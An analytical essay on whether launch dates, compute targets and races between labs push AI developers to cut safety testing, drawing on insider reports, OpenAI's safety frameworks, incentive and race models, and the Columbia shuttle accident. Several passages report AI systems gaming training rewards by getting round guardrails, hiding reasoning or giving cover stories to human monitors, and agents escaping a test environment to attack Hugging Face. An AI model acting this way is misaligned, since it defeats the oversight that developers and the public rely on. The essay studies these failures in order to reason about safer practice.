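# Release deadlines and compute targets as incentives for shipping unreliable AI systems

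## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, work to production targets such as launch dates, release schedules and quotas, which set goals for output, dates or spending rather than quality. They also run safety and reliability checks on a model before releasing it to the public, which takes time. Critics argue that when these checks conflict with a release date, developers put the date first and ship systems that failed their checks or never properly went through them. Developers answer that they test faster than they used to and hold a model back when it needs more work.

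David Robinson, who says he spent three and a half years at OpenAI and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned and wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks necessary. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Other insiders have complained anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that staff fear executives will choose profits over safety. Two OpenAI employees who had warned about weak monitoring said that executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times story that appeared in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who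 Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and blamed an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as the L.A. Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has yet tested the allegations.

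Robinson complains about the general level of care, the two employees describe a hurried test, and Bonta objects to how OpenAI ran its experiments. The claim at issue is that a released product had a defect that a longer test would have caught. None of these statements, as reported, identifies such a defect.

### From training run to public release

A frontier model begins with pretraining, a long and expensive computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. Later tuning makes the model a usable product. Much of this tuning is reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error and receives rewards for passing tests. Mills notes that more capable models also become better at gaming those rewards, sometimes by getting round safety guardrails, so tuning can introduce the kind of defect that later checks look for. OpenAI's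 *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would add a check during training.

The company uses a model internally during or after its training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into three stages, each with its own precautions: containment during research, close monitoring of the model's behaviour during internal deployment, and protection against misuse at scale during external deployment, when the public has access.

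OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's account of how it meets Californian and European law, is a usable guide to the evaluation process. OpenAI first runs "scalable" evaluations, which measure proxies for danger, and decides in advance what score suggests that a model may have reached a new risk tier. In the biological and chemical category, for example, a model reaches the second of three tiers when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI can supplement the scores with slower evidence from red-teaming, in which human experts try to make the model misbehave, consultations with specialists, and third-party evaluations, which OpenAI describes as resource-intensive. The test window is the time evaluators have with a model before its release.

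This framework leaves outside evaluation largely to the developer's discretion. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek external input, so a hurried team could skip it without breaking that provision. OpenAI went further in November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess the company's models and safeguards from within. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, they can see saved intermediate versions of a model, source code, test data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible.

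A release gate is a check that a model must pass before its release. At OpenAI, the last gate is a human judgement that draws on the scores. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. The company's leadership then makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's rule is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level unless further safeguards bring that risk down, and what counts as acceptable is also partly a matter of judgement.

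At launch, the developer publishes a system card (some call it a model card), which reports the model's tests, limits and safeguards. The developer then monitors use of the system through automated detection and human review, and its response teams investigate incidents and fix the causes. Robinson criticises OpenAI for relying heavily on "iterative deployment", in which it releases a system and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge.

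A launch date puts the most pressure on the end of development, because if training overruns and the date doesn't move, testing is the easiest thing left to shorten. A compute-spending target, which commits a developer to use a set amount of computing power or money by a set time, has its effect earlier, because it influences when the next training run starts and how large it is. Checks use the same supply of computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Companies also set dates for the start of training, and they can move them. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, pushed back the early training of its next model from November to January.

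The release schedule also affects risk reporting. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the risk report on its most capable models. Under its framework, it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

### Shortened, waived or lowered

A developer under pressure can shorten or skip a check, which is the oldest form of the complaint about OpenAI. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarised a Financial Times report that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the later model o3 had days. People involved said the testing was less thorough and lacked resources.

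It is a different matter when the developer runs the check in full, the model fails, and the company releases it anyway. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main set of rules on severe risks, leaves room for this because leadership can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. That power is not evidence that anyone has used it to release a failed model. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI has also honoured a failed check, delaying a model that "didn't quite meet the bar".

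The developer can also lower the standard so that the model passes. OpenAI's executive leadership is among those who may propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. A board committee oversees material changes, and the company promises to publish them, with reasons, within 30 days of making them. OpenAI could therefore release a model under a new rule before publishing that rule.

Not every new standard is a lower one. Constantin describes a rewriting of the Preparedness Framework that followed a serious security failure, which would not usually lead a company to relax its standards. An earlier revision is harder to classify. According to The Decoder, OpenAI began to treat a capability as risk-relevant only if it met all five of its criteria (plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible). This concentrates effort on the worst dangers, but it also means the gate does not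 apply to a danger that meets only four. Whether that counts as lowering the standard depends on what the company would otherwise have tested.

The distinction matters because an investigator has to look for each in a different place. Calendars and testers' recollections can reveal a shortened check. A waiver would appear in the minutes of a decision, which outsiders do not normally see. Anyone can find a lowered standard by comparing two versions of a public document, but there will be no failed test, because every model has officially passed.

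### Failures during testing and failures in a product

Some of the most widely discussed failures of 2026 happened before release. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into its public models but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments and training. If that is right, the attack is weak evidence about the reliability of the models customers were using at the time.

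The attack is still relevant because the reported instruction to keep the tests moving concerned the monitoring of models during testing, so a deadline may have weakened a safeguard. A model can also harm outsiders before it launches; an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." But losing control of an experiment is not the same as shipping an unreliable product, so for the claim about shipping, such an incident is evidence only of pressure on the checks.

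### Four links

For a production target to have caused the release of an unreliable system, four things must be true:

1. A target existed.
2. The target changed a check.
3. A defect shipped.
4. More time would have caught the defect.

Link 1 is usually easy to show, though an outsider may know only the announced date and not the internal one. Link 2 requires evidence that the deadline caused the thin testing, not just that both occurred. Thin testing can have other causes. DT Next reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, blamed its incidents on "very bad security" and "sloppy model training practices". A company can have both problems even when it is under no time pressure.

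Link 3 covers any of the three ways of weakening a check, as long as the defect reached users. It can also hold when link 2 does not, because even careful testing can miss defects.

Link 4 is a claim about something that did not happen, and is the hardest to establish. A general reason to find it plausible is that evaluators with more time should, on average, find more. OpenAI treats a one-time measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound because better tools and techniques may later reveal more.

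Some defects, however, escape any amount of testing before release. OpenAI holds that many risks of harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model in influence operations, are better handled by monitoring after deployment than by evaluation before it. Testing can also miss defects in models that behave differently under observation. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models have shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or producing a cover story for human monitors. An extra month of the same monitoring might therefore not reveal how these models behave when unobserved.

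An invented case shows how the first three links can hold without the fourth. A company promises its customers a medical assistant on 1 June. Training overruns, and managers cut the test window from four weeks to one to keep the date. The assistant ships on time, and in August users discover that it gives wrong drug doses when a question mixes Spanish and English. So there was a target, it shortened a check, and a serious defect shipped. But the original four-week plan contained only questions in English, and the released model passes when engineers run the whole plan on it. The deadline did damage the check, and the managers may deserve criticism, but the defect would have shipped anyway because catching it required a different kind of test. Real cases will seldom be this clear, since extra time often raises the chance of finding a defect without guaranteeing it.

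### What each kind of evidence can establish

The list below ranks kinds of evidence by how many links each can cover at its best, from most to fewest. A poorly run experiment is weaker evidence than a good witness's account, even though experiments rank higher.

| Kind of evidence | Links it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal records of an AI release, plus a rerun of the tests that the developer cut | 1 to 4, for that release | Outsiders rarely have access |
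| Field studies that compare similar work with and without a deadline or quota | 1 to 4, on average | The best of them come from other industries |
| Laboratory experiments that assign time pressure at random | 1 to 4, for the task in the laboratory | Small stakes and artificial tasks |
| Testimony from insiders | 1 and 2 | Partial view, possible grievance or loyalty |
| Incident reports on released systems | 3, sometimes 4 | Often silent on schedules |
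| Release dates and system cards | 1, sometimes part of 2 or 3 | The developer chooses what to publish |
| Economic theory | None for an actual release | Explains how link 1 could lead to the others |

Field studies and experiments test link 4 by comparing teams with and without deadlines. If teams with deadlines ship more defects than otherwise similar teams without them, then the deadlines caused some of those defects to ship, even if nobody can identify which ones. This is strong evidence about deadlines in general, but applying it to an AI developer requires a further argument that the developer's situation is similar to the one studied in the ways that matter.

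Most of the direct evidence about AI companies is testimony. A tester's account of a shortened check and an engineer's analysis of a later failure might together complete the chain of evidence, but only if both concern the same release and the same part of the testing. The embedded assessors could strengthen the evidence, because someone with a saved copy of a model and the original test plan can in principle run the missing tests.

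A fast release alone does not prove that testing was weak. Ten evaluators working for five days put in as many hours as one evaluator working for ten weeks, and automation can fit even more testing into the same number of days. Testing may also have begun on an earlier version of the model, or the release may be a modest revision of a system the developer has already examined at length. OpenAI's framework allows for lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model. Calendar time does matter for work that cannot be sped up by adding people or automation, such as red-teaming in which each attempt builds on the last. The contrast between six months for GPT-4 and days for o3 is therefore suggestive, but the testers' remarks about thoroughness and resources are stronger evidence. A list of the planned tests that evaluators dropped, with the reason for each, would be better evidence for link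 2 than the number of days spent testing.

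## Why a fixed date can shorten testing inside one company

Even without pressure from rivals or reckless behavior, a company can test too little when everyone can check whether it met its launch date but hardly anyone can judge how well it tested. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out the economics of such situations, known as multitask problems, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*.

### Paying for the task that shows

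In their model, an employer wants a worker to divide limited attention between two tasks but can measure only one of them. If the employer pays for the measurable task, the worker does more of it and takes the attention from the other. Piece rates in a factory, for example, can raise output at the expense of quality. How large a bonus the employer should offer depends on what the extra effort displaces. Leaving aside the worker's dislike of an uncertain income, the best bonus is

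`B1 − B2 × (C12 / C22)`

B1 is the value of a little more effort on the measurable task, and B2 is the same for the other task. The fraction, which comes from the worker's cost function, is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose each extra hour of launch work takes half an hour away from testing. If an hour of testing is worth more than twice as much as an hour of launch work, the best bonus for launch work is below zero. The fraction can be negative, because some work helps with both tasks. An engineer who automates a test suite gets the product out sooner and tests it better, which strengthens the case for rewarding speed.

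Holmstrom and Milgrom use completion dates as an example. Home remodelling contracts rarely reward the builder for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do. They argue that this is because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, while a homeowner can't easily measure attention to detail or good advice. They also prove that in the extreme case where the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, and the builder can move attention freely between tasks, the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus for speed. This result assumes that builders will do some decent work without a bonus.

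An AI developer's managers are closer to the homeowner's position. A launch date is exact and often public, but a short list of defects can mean either a sound model or a weak test. Managers can count the tests that evaluators ran, but rewarding a high count encourages evaluators to run many easy tests. So a strong reward for meeting the date will tend to take effort away from testing, unless the release gate measures quality well.

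Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks under a strong incentive and another does the rest under a weak one. A separate safety team follows this principle. Its evaluators can concentrate on testing, but when training overruns, they still get only the time left before the release date. To protect their testing time, they would need the power to delay the release. At OpenAI, for instance, the safety group can only make a recommendation to the leadership, which decides.

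### Admitting a delay or hiding a shortcut

Robert Austin of Harvard Business School modelled the developer's side of this conflict in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001). According to INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), he cites a team that was running late with software for a new manufacturing plant. The developers met their deadline by taking a shortcut they knew would eventually crash the system. The software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a delay would have.

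*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) presents Austin's model as a game. Two developers work for a manager who can't detect shortcuts. Each faces an unrealistic deadline with probability p and must then either report a delay or take a shortcut. A developer who reports a delay while the other appears to be on time suffers a career penalty, C. If one of them takes a shortcut, both suffer a quality penalty, Q1, because poor software damages the company's reputation.

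Suppose your colleague is honest and your own deadline is unrealistic. Reporting the delay hurts your career only if your colleague's deadline is realistic. If p is the probability that your colleague's deadline is unrealistic and C is the career penalty, the expected penalty for honesty is (1 − p) × C. Taking a shortcut instead means a loss of Q1, so honesty is the better choice when p is above 1 − Q1/C. Basten and colleagues used Q1 = 2 and C = 4, which puts the threshold at 50%.

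Below the threshold, developers take a shortcut whenever a deadline is unrealistic, so if 40% of deadlines are unrealistic, 40% of tasks contain a shortcut. At 60%, no tasks do, because missed deadlines are so common that they carry little stigma. A manager who adds slack and lowers the share of unrealistic deadlines from 60% to 40% would therefore make quality worse. According to INFORMS, Austin advises planning with generous estimates but giving developers tighter deadlines that few of them regularly meet.

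The result is fragile because above the threshold there is a second stable outcome, in which both developers take shortcuts because each expects the other to. When Basten and colleagues had 48 students play the game, those with an unrealistic deadline chose quality 25% of the time at p = 0.4 and 79% at p = 0.9. But their behavior did not switch cleanly at 50%, and at p = 0.75 they still took the shortcut in 44% of cases. In a second experiment, 124 students did small programming tasks, and the share choosing quality rose only from 43% to 60%. Unrealistic deadlines were also much more frequent at p = 0.9, so the share of all tasks in that experiment ending in a shortcut, which matters for the finished product, rose from 26% to 36% on the published counts.

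The remedy also depends on people being able to miss a deadline with little consequence. That may be true of an internal milestone, but it's much less true of a launch date the company has announced to customers and investors.

### A stopping rule for testing

How long should a company test if it counts all the costs? Suppose that a model enters testing with probability p0 of containing a serious defect, and that each week of testing removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, at a rate λ. After t weeks, the residual defect risk (the probability that a serious defect is still undetected when the system ships) is p0·exp(−λt). If such a defect would cause harm L and each week of delay costs c, the expected total cost is

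`c·t + L·p0·exp(−λt)`

Testing is worth continuing for as long as it prevents more harm than the delay costs. The two balance when λ·L·p0·exp(−λt) has fallen to c, which gives the best length of test:

`t* = (1/λ) · ln(λ·p0·L / c)`

For an invented model with p0 = 0.3, λ = 0.5, L = $200 million and c = $5 million, each week of testing removes about 39% of the remaining risk. The expected total cost is lowest after about 3.6 weeks of testing, which leaves a residual risk of 5%. That cost is $27.9 million, of which $10 million is expected harm and $17.9 million is delay.

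Now suppose that the company has promised to launch at week two. Shipping then would cost $32.1 million in delay and expected harm, about $4.2 million more than waiting. If missing the date carries a penalty above that amount, shipping at week two becomes the cheaper choice, and the residual risk is about 11%. Other dates give other thresholds:

| Promised date | Penalty above which shipping on the date is cheaper | Residual defect risk |
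|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $13.5 million | 18% |
| Week 2 | $4.2 million | 11% |
| Week 3 | $0.5 million | 7% |

If a release date is only slightly too early, even a very small penalty for missing it is enough to cut testing short, but this does little damage. The dangerous combination is a very early date and a very large penalty.

A far smaller penalty can still shorten testing if it falls on the person who decides when to ship. A manager who bears 1% of the company's delay costs and harms would ship at week two to keep a bonus of about $42,000. A rival that might release first adds to the cost of waiting.

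If automation doubles λ to 1, the best test length falls to about 2.5 weeks and the residual risk falls to 2.5%. In that case, a shorter test window in the release schedule is a sign of better testing. But when tests are very poor, with λ below about 0.083, the rule is to ship at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the delay. The sensible response would be to design better tests, but the formula leaves out that option.

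### Selling first and fixing later

Software companies can patch a product after release, which lowers L. In *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), Arora, Caulkins and Telang modelled how patching affects when vendors release their products. The cost of developing a patch is largely fixed, and sending it to one more customer costs almost nothing. A vendor with a large market therefore has more reason to release a buggier product early and patch it later.

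If patching halves L to $100 million in the invented case, the best testing time falls from 3.6 weeks to about 2.2, and the residual risk doubles to 10%. Expected harm stays at $10 million, because 5% of $200 million and 10% of $100 million are the same amount. The company's whole benefit from patching is an earlier release.

This isn't necessarily bad for the public. In the model of Arora and his co-authors, a software monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. But the company would choose the same 2.2 weeks if patching did nothing and the company expected users or strangers to bear half of the harm, and total expected harm would then be $20 million. An outsider who sees only the release date can't tell the two situations apart.

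Many AI companies sell access to models that they run on computers they control. According to *Patching the Cloud* (2015), these vendors bear a larger share of the costs of defects than vendors whose customers run the software themselves. This gives them a reason to test for longer, but they can also change the model for every user at once, which makes patching quicker and weakens that reason.

Patching works when a fault does its damage gradually and somebody notices it. It can't bring back a patient who died from a wrong dose, make private data secret again after a model has leaked it, or take back usable weapon instructions that a model has given someone. A developer also can't recall copies of model weights it has published. For harms like these, the ability to patch doesn't reduce L, so a company that shortens its tests because "we can fix it later" has miscalculated.

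### Normalization of deviance

The stopping rule requires an estimate of p0. A company's earlier releases are an obvious source, but a run of good luck can make the estimate too low. Suppose the invented company ships at week two, with an 11% risk, five times in a row. There is a 56% chance that none of the five releases contains a serious defect. If managers respond to that record by halving their estimate of p0 to 15%, they will test the next model for only 2.2 weeks. They will believe that the residual risk is 5% when it is 10%.

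The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people come to accept events that are not supposed to happen. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found it at NASA. The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003 with seven astronauts on board, after insulating foam from its fuel tank struck it during launch. The design requirements prohibited such debris, and engineers at first considered it dangerous. But foam kept coming off, the shuttles kept landing, and managers came to regard the damage as a maintenance job.

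In October 2002 a large piece of foam broke away from a part of the shuttle's tank that had shed foam before. Whenever NASA had noticed earlier losses from that part, it had classed them as anomalies, which engineers had to resolve or prove harmless before the next flight. This time managers chose a weaker classification, and two missions flew before the explanation was due, the second of which was Columbia's last. Part of the case for continuing to fly was that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights.

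NASA also had a fixed date. It had to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004 or risk losing political support for the station's growth. The date was realistic when managers approved it, but delays used up the spare time, and by late summer 2002 the plan required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the day. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but the workforce disagreed, and the board agreed with the workforce.

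It is unclear how far the date caused the accident. Station managers cut some testing to regain time, which is direct evidence that a production target reduced testing, but those tests were for the station, not the foam. The board's wording varies on the decision to keep flying. In one place it wrote that the schedule "appears to have influenced" the managers, and in another, more firmly, that the goal of launching the station section on time encouraged them to continue. The long habit of tolerating foam also contributed heavily to that decision.

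Barkett, Graham and colleagues argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) that AI developers are vulnerable to the same drift. They point to commercial pressure, false confidence from past success, safety findings that don't reach decision-makers, and weak outside oversight. They also claim that people who urge caution at AI companies now face the same burden of proof as a NASA contractor did before the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. According to the Columbia board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), NASA had required the contractor to prove that it was unsafe to launch.

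For AI, this is an analogy and not yet evidence. The paper acknowledges that it has no conclusive evidence and that "consistency is not proof". All three of its historical cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often organisations under similar pressure avoid one. The paper also cites the attack on Hugging Face, which shows that OpenAI's agents could escape their test environment, but not that earlier uneventful releases had led anyone to relax the safeguards. The Columbia board could measure NASA's drift against a written ban on debris, while AI developers mostly write and revise their own standards.

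Barkett and colleagues suggest that future research could date and code the public versions of developers' safety policies to see what prompts revisions. Developers who revise their policies in response to new safety information are probably learning, while normalization better explains revisions that follow competitive events.

### The case for deadlines

People without a deadline also waste time. Basten and colleagues note that developers who know a schedule has slack may slow down or add features that nobody needs. Evaluators can likewise test for too long if managers blame them for missed defects but not for delay. In the invented case, evaluators who act as though a week's delay costs $1 million, when it really costs $5 million, would test for 6.8 weeks. Residual risk would fall to 1%, but the total cost would be $36 million, more than if the company shipped at week two. A firm date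 in week four would help this company. The Columbia board thought that aggressive schedules are often a sign of a healthy institution, provided that somebody watches their effect on safety.

An early release can also reveal faults that no amount of internal testing would have found, because users do things that evaluators didn't think of. In the invented example of the medical assistant, the fault appeared only when users mixed Spanish and English. This is a good reason to release early to a small group, where a fault does limited damage and someone is looking for it. It is a much weaker reason to release early to everyone, and almost no reason to do so where the harm can't be undone.

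The spacing of deadlines also matters. BI, a Norwegian business school, reports research by Van Oorschot, Sengupta and Van Wassenhove (2018) on software teams that work in short cycles. They found that as schedule pressure mounts, teams pay less attention to detecting errors and take more shortcuts, which create further errors. Cycles of two to three months worked best. With too many intermediate deadlines, teams had no time to recover from one before the next arrived.

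## How competitors change the choice of release date

The invented company in the previous section could test its model for 3.6 weeks because a week's delay cost it only $5 million. In this section, it has a rival with a similar model. Each week there is a 10% chance that the rival launches first, which would cost the company $100 million of business. Losing part of the reward because a rival releases first is called preemption. It also happens outside software, and the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein have studied its effect on scientists who race to publish.

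### Losing the lead and losing customers

A 10% chance each week of losing $100 million raises the cost of delay by about $10 million a week, to $15 million. With the other numbers unchanged, the best length of test falls to about 1.4 weeks, the residual risk rises from 5% to 15%, and expected harm triples to $30 million. The extra $10 million a week is a linear approximation and slightly too high, because the company can lose its lead only once. Correcting for this gives a test of about 1.5 weeks and a residual risk of 14%.

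The pressure to release early comes from the chance that the rival will launch first, so it ends once the rival launches. The $100 million is then lost, a week's delay costs $5 million again, and the company should go back to testing for 3.6 weeks. A developer that rushes to release after a rival's launch needs some other reason to hurry, such as customers signing long contracts with whoever is already selling.

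Knowing the rival's launch date can do more damage than facing a vague threat. If the company learns that the rival will launch tomorrow, it can ship today without any testing, with a 30% chance of a serious defect and an expected cost of $60 million. Testing properly would cost $27.9 million plus the $100 million of lost business, so the company ships without testing.

Competitors also increase the loss from a defect, because customers can switch to them. If a visible failure would send $400 million of the company's business to competitors, that loss rises from $200 million to $600 million. The cost of delay has also tripled, so the two increases cancel out in the stopping rule, and the best testing period is again 3.6 weeks.

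| Situation | Cost of a week's delay | Loss from a defect | Best length of test | Residual defect risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | $5 million | $200 million | 3.6 weeks | 5% |
| A rival may launch first | $15 million | $200 million | 1.4 weeks | 15% |
| A rival may launch first, and a failure loses $200 million of business | $15 million | $400 million | 2.8 weeks | 7.5% |
| A rival may launch first, and a failure loses $400 million of business | $15 million | $600 million | 3.6 weeks | 5% |
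| The rival has already launched, and a failure loses $400 million of business | $5 million | $600 million | 5.8 weeks | 1.7% |

In the last case competition makes the company more careful than it would be alone. But this depends on buyers noticing the failure, and many won't notice, for example, subtly bad legal advice. Buyers must also be able to switch, which is hard for a business that has built its software around one model, and pointless if the rival's model has the same fault. Finally, the developer has to bear the loss. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that a company can't lose more than it is able to pay, so it may give too little weight to the largest harms.

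### A race with one winner

So far the rival's chance of launching has been a fixed number, but in practice rivals react to each other. When one cuts its tests, the other has less time for its own. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this reaction in a race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a rival's success is as good as the team's own, and at e = 1 it is as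 bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance at

`s = μ / (e × n)`

or at total safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher μ increases it, because skill then matters more to the result than cutting corners does.

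Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. For μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

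Knowing the runner-up's position is dangerous here because the leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, e. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity cuts that chance to 40%.

There are exceptions. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, extra teams make the race safer: at μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When μ and e are both low, the race can be safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own.

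For companies, it makes more sense to interpret e as the share of the reward that only the winner gets than as hostility. Even friendly firms will race hard if the winner gets the whole market.

### Luck and laggards

In that race the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. A state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability

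`1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))`

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time at m = 1 and 98% of the time at m = 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety buys a larger chance of winning.

Luck also changes the effect of information about rivals' capabilities. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. Requiring developers to disclose how capable their unreleased models are could therefore either relax the race or intensify it.

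They expect decisiveness to be high when a technology iterates on an existing one. Most new AI models do, which would put them near the dangerous end. But a small technical lead doesn't necessarily win the market, because customers also care about price and the tools they already use.

In an extension, the loser's conduct also affects the risk of disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's conduct has more influence relative to the winner's. The extension is closer to the situation of AI companies, because the company that finishes second usually releases its model too.

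Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, examine when a state will deploy a technology before it has learned to make it safe. A state that is far behind the leader, or only moderately hostile to it, holds back unless it catches up. The danger comes from a hostile state that is close enough behind to win by cutting corners, and the shared risk falls if that state catches up. They also find that safer technology can lead states to deploy more recklessly, which offsets some or all of the improvement. By contrast, in the stopping rule for a single company, better tests always reduced the residual risk.

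A leader might offer a laggard something in return for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. No court stands above states to enforce such a pact, so each side must have its own reason to comply. Companies can enforce contracts in court, although antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to.

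### When recklessness does no harm in the model

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy those who earn more, rather than assuming that they calculate their best strategy. An unsafe developer works v times as fast as a safe one and saves the cost of precautions, but has a probability r of a setback that wipes out its earnings. The faster developer takes the final prize, and equally fast developers share it.

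Han and colleagues derive two thresholds for races in which the final prize is near and worth far more than the income along the way. Developers as a group do better when everyone is safe if

`r > 1 − 1/v`

but safe behavior is the more likely to spread only if

`r > 1 − 1/(3v)`

The first threshold comes from comparing two unsafe developers with two safe ones. Both pairs split the prize, but the unsafe pair gets it v times as fast and keeps it with probability 1 − r. The second threshold depends on how each type fares against a mixture of opponents. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one. Added across the two kinds of opponent, the unsafe developer's share is three times the safe developer's, before accounting for speed and setbacks.

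If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is above 78%, recklessness dies out without enforcement. When it is below 33%, everyone is reckless and better off for it, because the time saved is worth more than the occasional setback. Han and colleagues conclude that rules to enforce safety would do harm there. Developers end up in a race that they would all prefer to run safely only when the risk is between the two thresholds. As the number of teams in each race rises above two, this middle zone grows until no level of risk is high enough for recklessness to die out without enforcement.

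When the final prize is far off, steady income matters more and developers usually behave safely. If the risk is low, they can then be more cautious than is in their own interest.

Welfare in the model is the average payoff of the developers. Han and colleagues report that the thresholds for a short race don't change if a setback also hurts the other racers, but the model leaves out effects on people outside the race. A reckless race below 33% is therefore good for the companies but could still be bad for everyone else.

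Skipping tests is also unlikely to make a company 1.5 times as fast. If a company needs 26 weeks to build a model and four to test it, dropping every test makes it only about 1.15 times as fast. The thresholds then fall to 13% and 71%, which narrows the zone where recklessness helps the group and widens the zone of conflict. The zone of conflict is widest when skipping tests adds almost no speed, because the model gives the whole prize to the leader, however small the lead, an assumption that Emery-Xu and colleagues relax.

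*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) extends this approach. Earlier work included developers who start safe and then copy their opponent's last move, and this paper adds developers who start unsafe and then copy. Under strong pressure to imitate success, the most successful strategy is to be unsafe throughout when the maximum risk is 10%, to start unsafe and then copy at 60%, and to start safe and then copy at 90%. Two developers who start unsafe and copy each other stay unsafe for the whole race, though either would have followed a safe opponent. The human players in the accompanying experiment also tended to follow an opponent's unsafe choice.

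Fernández Domingos and Han also cite newer models of races between states, by Polborn (2025) and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), that examine how competition and uncertainty can lead to risky deployment.

### Why drug companies don't race to the bottom

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they don't generally compete by skipping safety work. Askell and colleagues, then at OpenAI, think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. Competition still pushes companies towards the lowest standard they can get away with, but in these industries that standard is fairly high.

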